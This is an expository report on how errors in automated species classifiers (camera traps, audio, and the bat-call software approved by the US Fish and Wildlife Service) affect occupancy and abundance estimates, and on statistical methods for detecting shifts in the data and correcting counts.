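If software misses a tenth of the salmon passing a sonar, the count comes out about a tenth too low. In camera-trap surveys, however, the labels often go into a statistical model. An occupancy model, for example, needs only a record of whether a species appeared at a site in a given week. If ten pictures show a deer that week and the software recognizes six, the model receives the same record as if it had recognized all ten. A classifier that makes many errors could therefore still lead to the right estimate.

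Researchers have software and experts label the same pictures, then fit the same ecological model to each set of labels and compare the estimates. Any difference between the estimates must come from the labels. The comparison can't show whether the ecological model is right. If deer avoid the cameras, for example, both estimates may be too low and still agree.

### Four species in Gabon

In *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on pictures of Central African forest animals, then ran it on 23,868 pictures from 227 new camera stations in Gabon. Its first choice matched the expert's label for 78% of them. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* puts its accuracy at 90%, but the classifier reached that level only on a different measure, after the researchers had discarded more than a quarter of the pictures because the classifier's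 confidence was low.

The number of species recorded at each station was close to the number in the expert labels when the researchers kept every machine label. For each extra species in the expert labels, the software recorded 0.93 more. A confidence threshold of 0.9 reduced this to 0.75 because it also removed correct labels. The daily activity patterns of four species did not differ significantly from those based on expert labels at thresholds above 0.7.

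Occupancy estimates from software and expert labels agreed for three of the four species. At a threshold of 0.9, the software-based estimates explained 91% of the variation in the expert-based estimates for leopards, 82% for golden cats, 82% for forest elephants, and only 10% for chimpanzees.

Whytock and colleagues suspect that the classifier missed too many chimpanzees, but false detections are at least as plausible an explanation, since one wrong label can make an empty site look occupied. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier missed 12% of chimpanzee pictures, compared with 22% of golden cat pictures. About one in six of its chimpanzee labels was wrong, compared with one in 25 for golden cats.

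The researchers had also hoped to include gorillas, but only seven stations recorded them more than five times, too few to fit the models. The rarest animals tend to be missing from these comparisons for the same reason.

### SpeciesNet in three landscapes

Thornton and colleagues (2026) tested Google's SpeciesNet, with no human review of its labels, on camera-trap images from Washington state, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala. The Applied Ecologist's summary of the study, *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), describes the resulting species-distribution models for most mammals as remarkably similar to those based on expert labels. Both sets of models showed many of the same relationships with elevation and other landscape features.

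Results from machine and expert labels agreed in roughly 85–90% of cases, according to Washington State University's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days*. The university says the study covered only a small subset of the species a camera might record, and that very rare and easily confused species remain a problem. One of the study's authors helped create SpeciesNet.

AcademicJobs' *WSU's AI Revolution* gives more detail, but it is an unsigned summary on a recruitment website, so its figures are less certain. It reports a total of about 3.8 million pictures from 1,227 cameras. MegaDetector found and cropped the animals, and SpeciesNet labelled them. Automatic steps then removed low-confidence labels, replaced some labels with broader groups, used range maps to exclude unlikely species and smoothed the labels across each sequence of pictures. The researchers fitted a multi-species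 occupancy model. About 20% of the labels were wrong, yet average differences in occupancy were only 3 to 7 percentage points.

A difference of five percentage points matters little for a deer species that lives at 60% of sites, but it could double the estimate for a cat species that lives at 5% of them, or reduce it to zero. AcademicJobs lists margays (small spotted cats) among the difficult species, along with bobcats and lynx, which look alike, and domestic goats, which the software misidentified as mountain goats. It also describes the lynx and bobcat distributions in Washington as accurate, so the effect of confusing the two species is unclear. That effect matters for management because the Canada lynx is a threatened species.

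### Making classifiers worse on purpose

In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues looked for the point at which errors start to affect the results. They used 82,300 labelled pictures from Kenya's Maasai Mara and 40,308 from Bardia National Park in Nepal and the area around it. They made some classifiers worse by mislabelling 1% to 50% of the training pictures, and others by removing up to 99% of the training pictures. These percentages describe the training data, so a classifier trained with 10% wrong labels does not necessarily mislabel 10% of new pictures.

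| Estimate | Wrong training labels | Fewer training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Species per camera | Close to experts up to 10%, too low beyond that | Close with half the pictures; clearly too low with 10% of them in Kenya and 25% in Nepal |
| Daily activity | Similar to experts up to 10% | Similar with half the pictures |
| Occupancy response, zebra and elephant | Matched experts up to 10% | Matched with 10% of the pictures |
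| Occupancy response, rare or similar-looking species | Often wrong even with no added errors | Often wrong even with all the pictures |

The occupancy responses describe how animals react to people. In Kenya, the researchers estimated whether each species was more likely to live far from settlements and other development. In Nepal, they compared the national park with unprotected land. Expert labels showed that nilgai, a large antelope, were more common outside the park, but none of the classifiers reproduced this result. Nilgai had only 185 training pictures, while chital, a common deer whose response the classifiers recovered easily, had 8,715.

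The sambar, another deer, was more common inside the park according to the expert labels. The standard classifier missed this pattern, but some of the badly degraded ones found it. Bevan and colleagues concluded that this was probably a false signal. As the classifiers got worse, they labelled more kinds of animals as sambar, and these false detections happened to produce the same pattern as the expert labels.

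Classification accuracy was also a poor guide to whether the occupancy results were right. Accuracy fell when the researchers added wrong training labels, but classification error did not correlate with the error in the occupancy responses. Activity patterns were more closely tied to accuracy, probably because they depend on the time of every detection. Losing the night pictures, for example, can make an animal look more active by day.

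The test was easier than many real surveys because the training and test pictures were taken by the same cameras within about two months. The researchers also left out species with fewer than 20 expert labels in the test set. If a degraded classifier found fewer than 20 pictures of a species, that species dropped out of the activity comparison, so the worst failures did not lower the average score.

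### Rabbits and hares in Spain

Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, found much larger errors for a rare group of animals. They used 51,588 pictures from 35 cameras in Doñana National Park to compare expert labels with those of online volunteers and two classifiers, DeepFaune and an EfficientNet network that the researchers had trained mostly on local pictures. They then fitted occupancy models to the first 30 days of data. The table shows the median estimate across the park.

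| Animal | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 98% | over 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Wild boar | 90% | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Badger | 76% | 83% | 54% | 69% |
| Rabbits and hares | 24% | 17% | 55% | 76% |

False deer labels could hardly raise the deer estimate, because deer already lived at almost every site. Rabbits and hares were absent from most sites, so false labels could raise their estimate much more. Rabbits are the main prey of the endangered Iberian lynx, and disease has greatly reduced rabbit numbers. An estimate that rabbits and hares occupied 76% of sites instead of 24% could lead managers to believe that the lynx had plenty of food.

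In simulations, Santoro and colleagues found that precision affected the accuracy of occupancy estimates far more than recall did, because a classifier that misses an animal in one picture can still detect it in a later one, but later pictures don't correct a false label.

The comparison may understate DeepFaune's performance, because the researchers used its lowest allowed confidence threshold, 0.25. A stricter threshold might have removed many of the false rabbit and hare identifications. In *Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring*, Lonsinger, Dart and colleagues (2023) also found that wrong species labels led to wrong occupancy estimates, but raising the threshold to 95% did not consistently help. They got reliable estimates from a semi-automated method in which software only separated empty pictures from the rest. This reduced the manual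 work by 97.7%.

### Wallaby numbers at four thresholds

Estimates of abundance can be even more sensitive to the threshold. Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Thresholds*, estimated the number of wallabies and pademelons (small relatives of wallabies) around 33 cameras on King Island, Tasmania. Their model infers abundance from weekly records of whether each camera detected any of these animals, since a site with more animals is more likely to have a detection in any given week.

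The researchers had 194 weekly records. They checked the software's output by hand, then repeated the analysis with unchecked labels at four thresholds.

| Labels | Weeks with a false detection | Weeks with a missed detection | Estimated animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by hand | – | – | 142 |
| No threshold | 15 | 5 | 241 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 8 | 18 | 181 |
| Threshold 0.75 | 4 | 24 | 148 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 3 | 27 | 117 |

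The labels with no threshold had the fewest mislabeled weeks but gave the worst estimate, because most of their errors were false detections. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.8 changed only four of the 194 records but reduced the estimate by 21%.

All four estimates fall within the 95% interval for the hand-checked estimate, 63 to 254 animals. But that interval describes uncertainty about the population, and all four estimates used the same pictures of the same population. An agency that used a threshold of 0.75 one year and 0.8 the next could mistake the resulting drop in its estimate for a decline in the population. The researchers identified 0.75 as the best threshold only by comparing the results with the hand-checked labels, which had taken three people about two weeks to produce.

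### Where moderate error is tolerable

Thornton and colleagues attribute the close agreement in their study to repeated observations. If a classifier has a recall of 60% and a deer appears in ten pictures in a week, the chance of missing it in all ten is about one in 10,000, assuming independent errors. Errors in consecutive pictures are rarely independent, but a common animal will usually return, so the classifier may detect it in later pictures.

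Speed is the other argument for automation. Thornton's team usually needs six or seven months to label a survey by hand, but the software takes a few days. Anschau and colleagues cite a review of Australian camera surveys in which the median delay between the end of data collection and publication was two to three years. A manager may reasonably prefer a roughly correct estimate from this year to an exact one from three years ago.

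Repetition helps much less when animals are scarce. If a lynx appears in only one picture, the same classifier has a 40% chance of missing it. False detections also distort estimates more for rare species, as the results for rabbits and hares in Doñana show. The evidence therefore supports using unchecked labels for common, distinctive animals such as deer, which hunting quotas often cover. It is much weaker for the rare species that listing decisions usually concern.

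Software gave good estimates of species richness, the number of species per camera, in Gabon, Kenya and Nepal, but common species make up most of that number. A survey of which species live in a reserve depends more on the rare ones. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, warns that the limits of classifiers matter most in such surveys and for rare or recently described animals.

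Some tests of agreement are also easier to pass when a species is rare. If researchers test for a significant difference between two estimates, or check whether their intervals overlap, a small sample makes a real difference harder to detect. Two estimates for a rare cat may pass only because both are very uncertain.

There is less evidence for bird sounds. In their German farmland study, Ogawa and colleagues compared the classifier's results with birds that human observers had found, rather than with expert labels of the same recordings. Observers can see silent birds that a recorder would miss, so a disagreement does not necessarily mean that the classifier was wrong.

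Agencies can have people check only part of a classifier's output. Idaho's wildlife agency uses SpeciesNet for a first pass, and people then verify the species, according to Google Research's *Where wild things roam*. For ecological models that need only weekly records, Anschau and colleagues suggest that reviewers could stop at the first confirmed detection each week, so they would look through all the pictures only for weeks in which they don't find the species.

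### Agreement after conditions change

A comparison with expert labels tests the classifier on one set of pictures. Whytock and colleagues used new stations and a different camera model, a more demanding test than most, but they did not follow those stations to see whether the agreement lasted. None of these studies tested whether machine and expert labels would give the same trend over several years.

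The Spanish results suggest how large a false trend could be. If the park had used EfficientNet for one survey and DeepFaune for the next, its estimate for rabbits and hares could have risen from 55% to 76% with no change in the animals. A new camera or a change in vegetation could have a similar effect.

A classifier's precision also falls when the species becomes rarer, which can make an earlier validation misleading. Burkard, Francazi and colleagues, in *Automated single species identification in camera trap images*, studied grey herons at Swiss streams. Herons appeared in 12% of daytime pictures at one camera, in 1.3% across all cameras, and in none at three cameras. Precision measured at the first of these cameras would therefore be too high for most of the others.

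Whytock and colleagues support fully automated analysis, but only for clearly defined questions and with regular checks on new samples of pictures. They warn that accuracy could change with field methods or the environment, for example after heavy snow.

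## Methods for noticing a shift and correcting the count

Validating a classifier before a survey cannot show how well it will work when conditions change later, so an agency has to keep checking it. The cheapest checks need no new labels.

### Alarms that need no new labels

An agency can compare each month's confidence scores with those from the period when it validated the classifier. For example, it can plot, for each period, the share of clips that score below each value, then measure the area between the two curves. It can similarly compare image features, the numbers a neural network computes from a picture before choosing a label.

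An agency can also track the mix of species. Jeon and colleagues did this by adding up how much each species' share of the pictures changed from one period to the next. They had correct labels, but an agency without them would have to use the classifier's labels, so an increase in errors could look like a change in the mix.

These alarms go off easily. With 1,000 independent clips, the curve of scores will usually lie within about 4 percentage points of its long-run shape, and with 100,000 clips, within about 0.4 points. With that many clips, almost any change in weather or season will produce a statistically significant shift in scores, even if it doesn't affect accuracy.

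An alarm also can't distinguish a real population change from a loss of accuracy. In the earlier example, 2,000 of 100,000 clips contain red snapper, and the classifier has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. Suppose a new recorder blurs 500 of the snapper clips so badly that they score like clips without snapper. Then 1,500 clips score like snapper and 98,500 like background. The split is the same if the recorder doesn't change but snapper disappear from 500 of the clips. In both cases, the classifier makes about 2,185 detections and the scores have the same distribution, so no calculation based on the scores alone can distinguish the two.

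Image features might reveal the new recorder, but not how much it reduced the classifier's accuracy. If snapper declined in the same year, the agency still couldn't tell how much of the drop in detections came from the recorder and how much from the decline.

The retraining rules that Jeon and colleagues tried relied on similar signals and did no better than guessing. Choosing correctly each time whether to retrain would have raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points. They tested whether the rules could predict when retraining would help, which is not quite the same as detecting a fall in accuracy, but the results give little reason to trust such alarms on their own. The alarms are probably best used to decide when to pay for new labels.

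### Prediction sets at new cameras

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a list of possible species, chosen so that the list contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The agency runs the classifier on labelled calibration pictures and gives each picture a score equal to one minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct species. It then finds the cutoff that 90% of these scores fall below. For each new picture, it lists every species whose score is below the cutoff.

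The guarantee requires the new pictures to be exchangeable with the calibration pictures, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of conditions and species. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all pictures, so most of the lists for pictures of a rare species could omit that species while the overall figure stayed at 90%.

In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, two researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm used the iWildCam data to test such lists at new cameras. With 300 calibration pictures from other cameras, the lists contained the right species only 79.6% of the time, so they left it out about twice as often as promised.

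The researchers then tried to correct the cutoff with 300 unlabelled pictures from the new cameras. Without labels, they could not know how the correct species would score there, so they calculated an upper limit on the error from two extreme cases, one where the classifier's probabilities are exactly right and one where they are unrelated to the correct species. They then reweighted the calibration pictures to reduce that limit. This raised coverage to 88.2%, while another version of the method reached 85.2%.

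The lists also grew from an average of 24 species to 46, out of 182 categories. Calibrating with labels from the new cameras gave 90.0% coverage with 52 species per list, so the classifier itself was very uncertain about those cameras' pictures. An agency can use lists this long to flag pictures for a reviewer, but it can't count animals from them.

Two existing methods gave 95% and 68% coverage on the same pictures, and an agency without labels could not have known which to trust. The new method also doesn't guarantee 90% coverage after a shift, and it can make coverage worse if there has been little or no shift. It assumes that a reweighted set of old pictures can represent the new ones. An unnoticed shift would break this assumption if the classifier became confidently wrong, because its scores on the unlabelled pictures would look normal.

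### Reviewing a random sample

Experts can measure accuracy directly by labelling a random sample of clips from each site and period. Labelling only the accepted detections is not enough, because it cannot distinguish a recording fault from a real decline. In the snapper example, precision falls from 62% to about 55% whether the recorder blurs a quarter of the snapper clips or snapper disappear from a quarter of them.

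After a real decline, about 0.3% of the clips that the software rejected contain a missed snapper, compared with 0.8% after the recorder change. A reviewer who checked 3,000 rejected clips would expect to find snapper in about 9 of them after a decline and 24 after the recorder change, which is usually enough of a difference to tell the two causes apart.

Measuring recall accurately takes more work. The table shows how many clips reviewers would have to read to estimate precision and recall to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. It uses the original recall and false-positive rate, and the recall figures assume that the agency already knows how many of its detections are correct.

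| | 2,000 clips with snapper | 200 clips with snapper |
|---|---|---|
| Clips accepted | 2,580 | 1,158 |
| Snapper clips missed | 400 of 97,420 rejected | 40 of 98,842 rejected |
| Accepted clips to read for precision | 320 | 160 |
| Rejected clips to read for recall | 8,700 | 49,000 |

When snapper are rare, reviewers would have to check half the clips the software rejected. A small sample can be badly misleading. If they checked only 320 rejected clips in the first case, they would have a 27% chance of finding no snapper and concluding that recall was perfect. If they found three, they would estimate recall at 64%.

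These numbers apply to one site and period, or to an average over several. They also assume that the clips are independent, and neighbouring clips from one video usually aren't. An agency can reduce the reviewing needed by sampling more of the clips that scored just below the threshold and giving each one less weight in the estimate. But if a shift makes fish look like background, the missed fish will be in some of the lowest-scoring clips, which reviewers would sample least.

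Random review still works when the classifier becomes less accurate, as long as the reviewers are right. Murky water or heavy compression can hide a fish from both people and software, and the measured recall would then stay high even though fish were missed. Haucke and colleagues checked camera-trap days with high scores for a species that was missing from the labels, and found that the annotators had sometimes overlooked or misnamed the animal.

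### Prediction-powered inference

An agency can use the same random sample to correct its count without estimating recall separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to do this, based on an older technique from survey sampling. The corrected count is

A − M × (average error in the reviewed sample)

where A is the number of detections and M is the number of clips, as in the count equation. The error for a clip is 1 if the classifier reported a snapper that wasn't there, −1 if it missed one, and 0 if it was right.

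In the earlier case, the new recorder reduced recall to 0.6 and the classifier made 2,180 detections. If reviewers labeled 5,000 random clips from the same season, they would expect to find 100 clips with snapper, 40 of which the classifier missed, and 49 false detections. False detections would then exceed misses by 9, or 0.0018 per clip. Over 100,000 clips, that is a surplus of 180 detections, and subtracting it from 2,180 gives the true number, 2,000. The correction with outdated error rates gave 1,494.

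The interval has to allow for the fact that reviewing a different sample of clips could have given a different estimate. Its half-width is 1.96 × M × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of clips reviewed. Here the half-width is about 370 clips, so the estimate is 2,000 ± 370. The published formula adds a second term because it treats the unreviewed clips as a sample too. An agency counting a fixed set of footage doesn't need that term because it knows the machine total exactly.

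That is barely better than ignoring the classifier and scaling up the 100 snapper clips that reviewers found, which would give 2,000 ± 390. The classifier helps so little because it made 89 errors in a sample with only 100 snapper clips. If it had a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the margin would shrink to about 195.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the correction that first multiplies every machine label by a number λ. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable choice makes its variance no larger than that of an estimate from human labels alone. In the snapper example, the best λ is about 0.54, which reduces the margin from 370 clips to 320. If two yearly counts each had a margin of 370, they would still have to differ by about 520 clips before the agency could be confident of a real change.

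The number of human labels saved varies widely. In a test on 1,596 labelled parcels of the Amazon, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 21 human labels to show that forest had disappeared, compared with 35 without the machine predictions. For a question about gene activity, they needed 764 instead of 900. In every application they tested, the uncorrected predictions gave an interval that missed the true value.

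The basic method assumes that the reviewed clips and the rest come from the same distribution. If the reviewers had labelled their 5,000 clips before the recorder changed, they would have found an average surplus of 580 detections per 100,000 clips. Subtracting that from 2,180 gives 1,600, which is 20% too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to certain kinds of shift, but an agency that hasn't noticed a shift wouldn't know to use the extension.

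### Detector-guided sampling

A random sample of a rare animal consists mostly of clips without it. Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, use the detector to pick a more useful sample. Suppose an agency wants to know how many birds passed a station over a season. The detector counts the birds on every night, and the agency picks nights for review at random, with a chance proportional to the detector's count. A person then counts the birds on each chosen night. The estimate is

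(detector's total) × (average of human count ÷ detector's count)

If the detector reports 10,000 birds in total and people count 80% as many on average, the estimate is 8,000. The margin of error depends on how much that ratio varies from night to night. If people check 30 nights and the ratio's standard deviation is 0.3, the margin is about 1,070 birds.

Perez and colleagues tested the method on two tasks: counting bird roosts in weather-radar images from 12 stations around the Great Lakes over 20 years, and counting buildings damaged by the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia. The best roost detectors had an average precision of only about 50%, and people had previously spent 184 hours checking nearly 64,000 detections. On these tasks, the method needed 9 to 12 times less labelling than choosing images at random. But the true roost counts came from people checking and correcting the detector's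 output, so the test provides little evidence about roosts that the detector missed completely.

Those misses are the method's main weakness, because its estimate is unbiased only if the detector's count is above zero wherever there are birds. Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to each count, but the size of that amount affects how reliable the estimate is. For example, there might be ten birds on each of 1,000 nights, half of which are foggy. The detector counts correctly on clear nights and finds nothing in fog, and the agency replaces each zero with 0.01. If the agency reviews 100 nights, it has a 90% chance of choosing no foggy ones. It would then estimate about 5,000 birds instead of 10,000, with no apparent uncertainty. If it chose one foggy night, the estimate would be about 55,000.

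If the agency added one bird to every night's count instead, about 8% of its reviews would fall on foggy nights. This would make the method less efficient when the detector works well, but would protect against an unnoticed shift that makes the detector miss animals.

One sample can also provide counts for several regions or periods, such as separate management areas. An area with no reviewed images gets an estimate of zero, which an agency should treat as missing data.

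### Models that use the scores directly

Occupancy models usually need a yes or no for each visit, so an agency has to choose a confidence threshold. Continuous-score occupancy models use the classifier's score directly. Rhinehart, Turek and Kitzes introduced the original version in 2022, according to Haucke and colleagues. It assumes that scores follow one bell curve when the species is in the recording and another, centered on a lower score, when it isn't.

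Let L be how many times more likely a score is under the upper curve than under the lower one, and let p be the chance that a recording from an occupied site contains the species. Each recording multiplies the odds that the site is occupied by

(1 − p) + pL

If p is 0.1 and L is 20, the odds that a site has owls rise by a factor of 2.9, so a 20% chance becomes about 42%. In the basic occupancy model, one accepted detection would raise that chance to 100%.

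The model assumes that all sites share the same two curves. Suppose the lower curve is centred on 0 and the upper one on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a new microphone adds 1 to every score, the L for each of its recordings becomes 20 times larger, and sites with the new microphone will look occupied.

Haucke and colleagues found that the assumption was only approximate even without new equipment. Recordings with a scarlet tanager had an average raw score of 11.0. Recordings without one averaged 8.4 at sites where the bird occurred and 7.3 at sites with no sign of it. Missed labels may explain part of the gap between sites. The classifier may also give higher scores to backgrounds typical of the species' habitat.

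The original model estimates the curves and occupancy together, so an error in one can distort the other. Haucke and colleagues first fit the curves, using the scores and any human labels, then hold the curves fixed while estimating occupancy. They tested both versions in 30 pairs of simulated surveys in which scores rose with a change in habitat. Their version estimated habitat's effect on occupancy more accurately but predicted occupancy at individual sites less accurately.

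*Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* applies a similar idea to the body condition of deer, which experts rate from 1 to 5. Software gives each picture a confidence for each of the five ratings. The model treats the deer's true condition as unknown, and both the human ratings and the software's confidences as imperfect evidence of it. The field data covered 2,766 camera placements in North Carolina, with 104,464 pictures rated by software and only 92 ratings by people.

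The model estimated that deer were in better condition in green, open habitat. A simpler model, which excluded the 30% of picture sequences with low-confidence ratings, did not show this difference. Nobody had independent measurements to show which result was right.

The researchers compared the methods in simulations, where they knew the true values. The table shows each method's average squared error in estimating one environmental effect, whose true size was 0.2.

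| Data used | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Human ratings of 10% of pictures | 0.0103 |
| Software ratings above 90% confidence | 0.0069 |
| All software confidences | 0.0026 |
| All software confidences and human ratings of 10% of pictures | 0.0025 |

Keeping all the confidences helped much more than adding human ratings. But the simulated software gave the same average confidences for a given condition at every camera, as the model assumed. The model lets picture quality affect how much the confidences vary, but not whether they are too high or too low on average. If shade made the software rate deer as thinner, the model could attribute the difference to forest. With 92 human ratings, most camera placements had none that could reveal such an error. The researchers expect human labels to matter more for species identification, and have not yet extended the model to occupancy or abundance.

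### Choosing which recordings to review

Haucke and colleagues combined their occupancy model with ACORN, a method for choosing which recordings people should review. It estimates how much reviewing each recording would reduce uncertainty about occupancy and about the effects of habitat and survey conditions. People label the most informative recordings, then the software updates the model and chooses again. A recording with an uncertain label may be a poor choice if other recordings have already established whether the species lives at that site.

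The ACORN study tested its method on 50 bird species, using 1,302 recordings from 104 sites in eastern North America, and on 25 species from the 2022 iWildCam data. Perch v2 scored the sounds and SpeciesNet scored the pictures. The benchmark was an ordinary occupancy model fitted to the complete human labels. The table shows the median number of reviews needed to bring the estimated chance of occupancy at each site within an average of 10 percentage points of the benchmark for birds and 5 for camera traps. One review covers a whole recording, usually ten minutes long, or all of a camera's pictures from one day.

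| How reviewers chose | Bird recordings | Camera-trap days |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring scores | 340 | 825 |
| At random, with scores in the model | 305 | 375 |
| Highest scores first, with scores in the model | 130 | 125 |
| ACORN | 35 | 50 |

Haucke and colleagues estimate that, compared with reviewing everything, ACORN would reduce review time from 217 hours to 10 for one bird species and from 125 hours to 3.5 for one camera-trap species. Compared with reviewing the highest scores first, as many ecologists already do, it would save about 19 hours per bird species and 5 per camera-trap species. Reviewing the highest scores first took slightly fewer reviews than ACORN to estimate how survey conditions affect bird detections.

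The tests included only the most common species in each dataset, because very rare ones are hard to model even with complete labels. ACORN also relies on the same two score curves at every site, and Haucke and colleagues warn that new backgrounds or sensors could shift them. An unnoticed shift could distort both the estimates and the choice of recordings to review, leading reviewers away from the sites where the classifier has started to fail.

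ACORN selects recordings that are unrepresentative by design, so error rates measured on them don't apply to the rest of the survey. An agency would still need a separate random sample to measure recall or to use the basic form of prediction-powered inference.

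## Approved bat-call software in endangered-species surveys

An agency can also test classifiers before anyone uses them and accept results only from those that pass. The US Fish and Wildlife Service does this with software that identifies bats by their calls. The software helps show whether protected bats live where a company or public body plans to clear trees for a project such as a road, pipeline or wind farm.

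The surveys cover three bat species. The Indiana bat has had federal protection since 1967. The Service listed the northern long-eared bat as threatened in 2015 and as endangered in 2022, according to *Range-wide Indiana Bat and Northern Long-eared Bat Survey Guidelines* (Kuczynska and Utrup, 2026). In 2022, the Service also proposed listing the tricolored bat as endangered.

Developers don't have to survey for bats, but those who don't may have to assume that the bats are present. Those who do survey can catch bats in nets, record their calls, or do both. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Range-wide Indiana Bat and Northern Long-Eared Bat Survey Guidelines* (2026) require a minimum number of recorder-nights (one recorder running for one night) for each 123 acres (50 hectares) of habitat. The minimum is 10 for Indiana bats and 14 for the other two species covered. The Service chose these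 numbers to give 90% confidence in a survey that finds no bats.

Bat species are hard to identify by their calls because bats use calls mainly to navigate and find insects. The calls are simpler than birdsong, and a bat changes them when it flies close to vegetation. The Indiana, northern long-eared and little brown bats all belong to the genus *Myotis*, whose members sound much alike.

### The approval test

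The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service sets the pass marks for bat-call software, and the Virginia Cooperative Fish and Wildlife Research Unit, part of the U.S. Geological Survey, runs the tests. The Service's *Testing Procedures, Performance Criteria and Approval Process* (2019) describes how the tests work. The unit keeps a library of more than 2,500 call files from bats whose species is certain, such as bats that researchers caught, identified and released. The library also contains recordings of rain, insects, flying squirrels and other sounds that recorders pick up. It excludes files that developers used to train their software.

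For each new program, the unit draws ten random test sets with calls from 13 species. It runs each set once in full, once without Indiana bats and once without northern long-eared bats. To pass the test for either of these two species, the program must report that species in all 20 runs that include it and in no more than two of the ten that don't.

The Service made the first mark stricter because missing a bat can lead to a protected animal being harmed. Surveys may already miss up to 10% of the places where Indiana bats live, before any software errors. The second mark is fairly easy to pass by luck. A program that wrongly reported a species in 30% of the runs where it was absent would still have a 38% chance of passing.

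Approval applies to one version of a program, at the settings used in the test. Developers must submit a new version if they change the classifier, the statistical test that follows it, or any other code that could affect the species labels. If an update changes none of these, the Service approves it without a new test, because the same recordings should produce the same results.

That reasoning covers changes in the software but not in the recordings. An unchanged classifier can become less accurate if surveyors switch recorders or the mix of bats changes, and the 2019 procedure does not require a new test in either case. The 2026 guidelines deal with some of these risks separately. They bar one inexpensive recorder, the AudioMoth, pending more testing, and no program is approved for areas where the target bats overlap with similar western species.

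### The nightly likelihood test

A single file labelled "Indiana bat" is weak evidence that the species was present, because the classifier may have misread another species' call. Approved programs therefore apply a likelihood test to each night's files at each site to check whether more files are labelled as the target species than misread calls of other species would produce.

Wildlife Acoustics, which makes the approved program Kaleidoscope Pro, explains the calculation on its website. The program starts with the number of files under each label and a confusion matrix of its known error rates. It finds the mix of species that best explains the labels, then finds the best explanation that leaves out the target species. The p-value is

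p = (likelihood of the labels without the target) / (likelihood with the best mix)

A value of 0.05 or less counts as evidence that the species was present.

Suppose a recorder picks up 500 files of a common lookalike, and the classifier misreads 2% of them as the target species. That gives about 10 false identifications, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3. If the recorder also picks up five files of the target species that night and the classifier labels them all correctly, the total will be about 15. Chance alone could easily produce five extra misidentifications, so the test cannot distinguish the real calls from misread ones.

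The table applies the formula to this night and three others. The program's assumed misread rate is always 2%, and each row uses the average number of false files.

| Lookalike files | True misread rate | Real target files | Files labelled as target | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 5 | 15 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 2% | 9 | 19 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 2% | 4 | 5 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 4% | 0 | 20 | 0.02 |

The target species needs about nine files to pass the test on a busy night but only four on a quiet one. In the last row, the test reports a species that isn't there because the classifier makes twice as many errors as the program assumes. Dense vegetation near the recorder could cause those extra errors.

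Wildlife Acoustics acknowledges that error rates vary from site to site. It measured its classifier's error rates by training on half of its recordings and testing on the other half, so the resulting error matrix describes an average site. The company also warns that a high p-value does not prove that a species is absent.

### Fewer bats after white-nose syndrome

White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease of hibernating bats, was first documented in the United States in 2006. It has since killed millions of bats and reduced some *Myotis* populations by more than 90%. *Assessing Summer and Winter Trends in Occupancy, Detection, and Activity* (2026) places northern long-eared and tricolored bats among the species that declined most.

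*Maximum likelihood estimators are ineffective for acoustic detection of rare bat species* (Hopp, Solick and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for Fort Drum, an army base in northern New York, before and after the disease arrived.

| | 2004–2007 | 2008–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Little brown bat | 49.0% of files | 15.7% |
| Tricolored bat | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Indiana bat | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Northern long-eared bat | 0.7% | 0.3% |
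| Bat files per night, all species | about 174 | about 73 |

This label shift made the likelihood test less useful. At the later proportions, a recorder would have to collect more than 3,000 bat files in one night for ten of them to be from northern long-eared bats.

Hopp and colleagues measured how many files the likelihood test needs to report a species reliably. They built 5,625 artificial nights for each of two programs, Kaleidoscope Pro and SonoBat, using only files that program had labelled correctly. Any failure to report a species therefore came from the likelihood test, not the classifier. Both programs needed about 8 to 10 files to report Indiana or northern long-eared bats reliably. For tricolored bats, Kaleidoscope needed 10 and SonoBat 6.

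The researchers then modelled typical nights at Fort Drum, where nine species live. Kaleidoscope reported only three of the nine when a night had 75 files, and eight when it had 475. Recorders at many proposed wind farms collect far fewer files. In an earlier study of 50 such sites, none averaged more than 15 bat passes per recorder per night.

Before the disease, the modelled version of Kaleidoscope could report Indiana bats from as few as one to five real Indiana bat files. It probably seemed this sensitive because it also misread some little brown bats as Indiana bats, and these false files pushed the total high enough for the program to report the species. Once little brown bats declined, the false files no longer raised the total. Hopp and colleagues caution that the real program may correct for such errors better than their model did.

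Field recordings show a similar pattern. Ford, De La Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Second Guessing the Maximum Likelihood Estimator Values for Bat Surveys*, examined 4,873 nights of recordings from individual sites, which the Service had collected in 2020 and 2021 to set its survey rules. Most nights when the software labelled at least one file as an Indiana or northern long-eared bat but the p-value was above 0.05 had fewer than 15 such files and many more from other high-pitched bats. *Assessing Tricolored Bat Acoustic Monitoring for Regulatory Purposes* (2025) found the same for tricolored bats on nights with fewer than 20 files, when eastern red bats made most of the calls.

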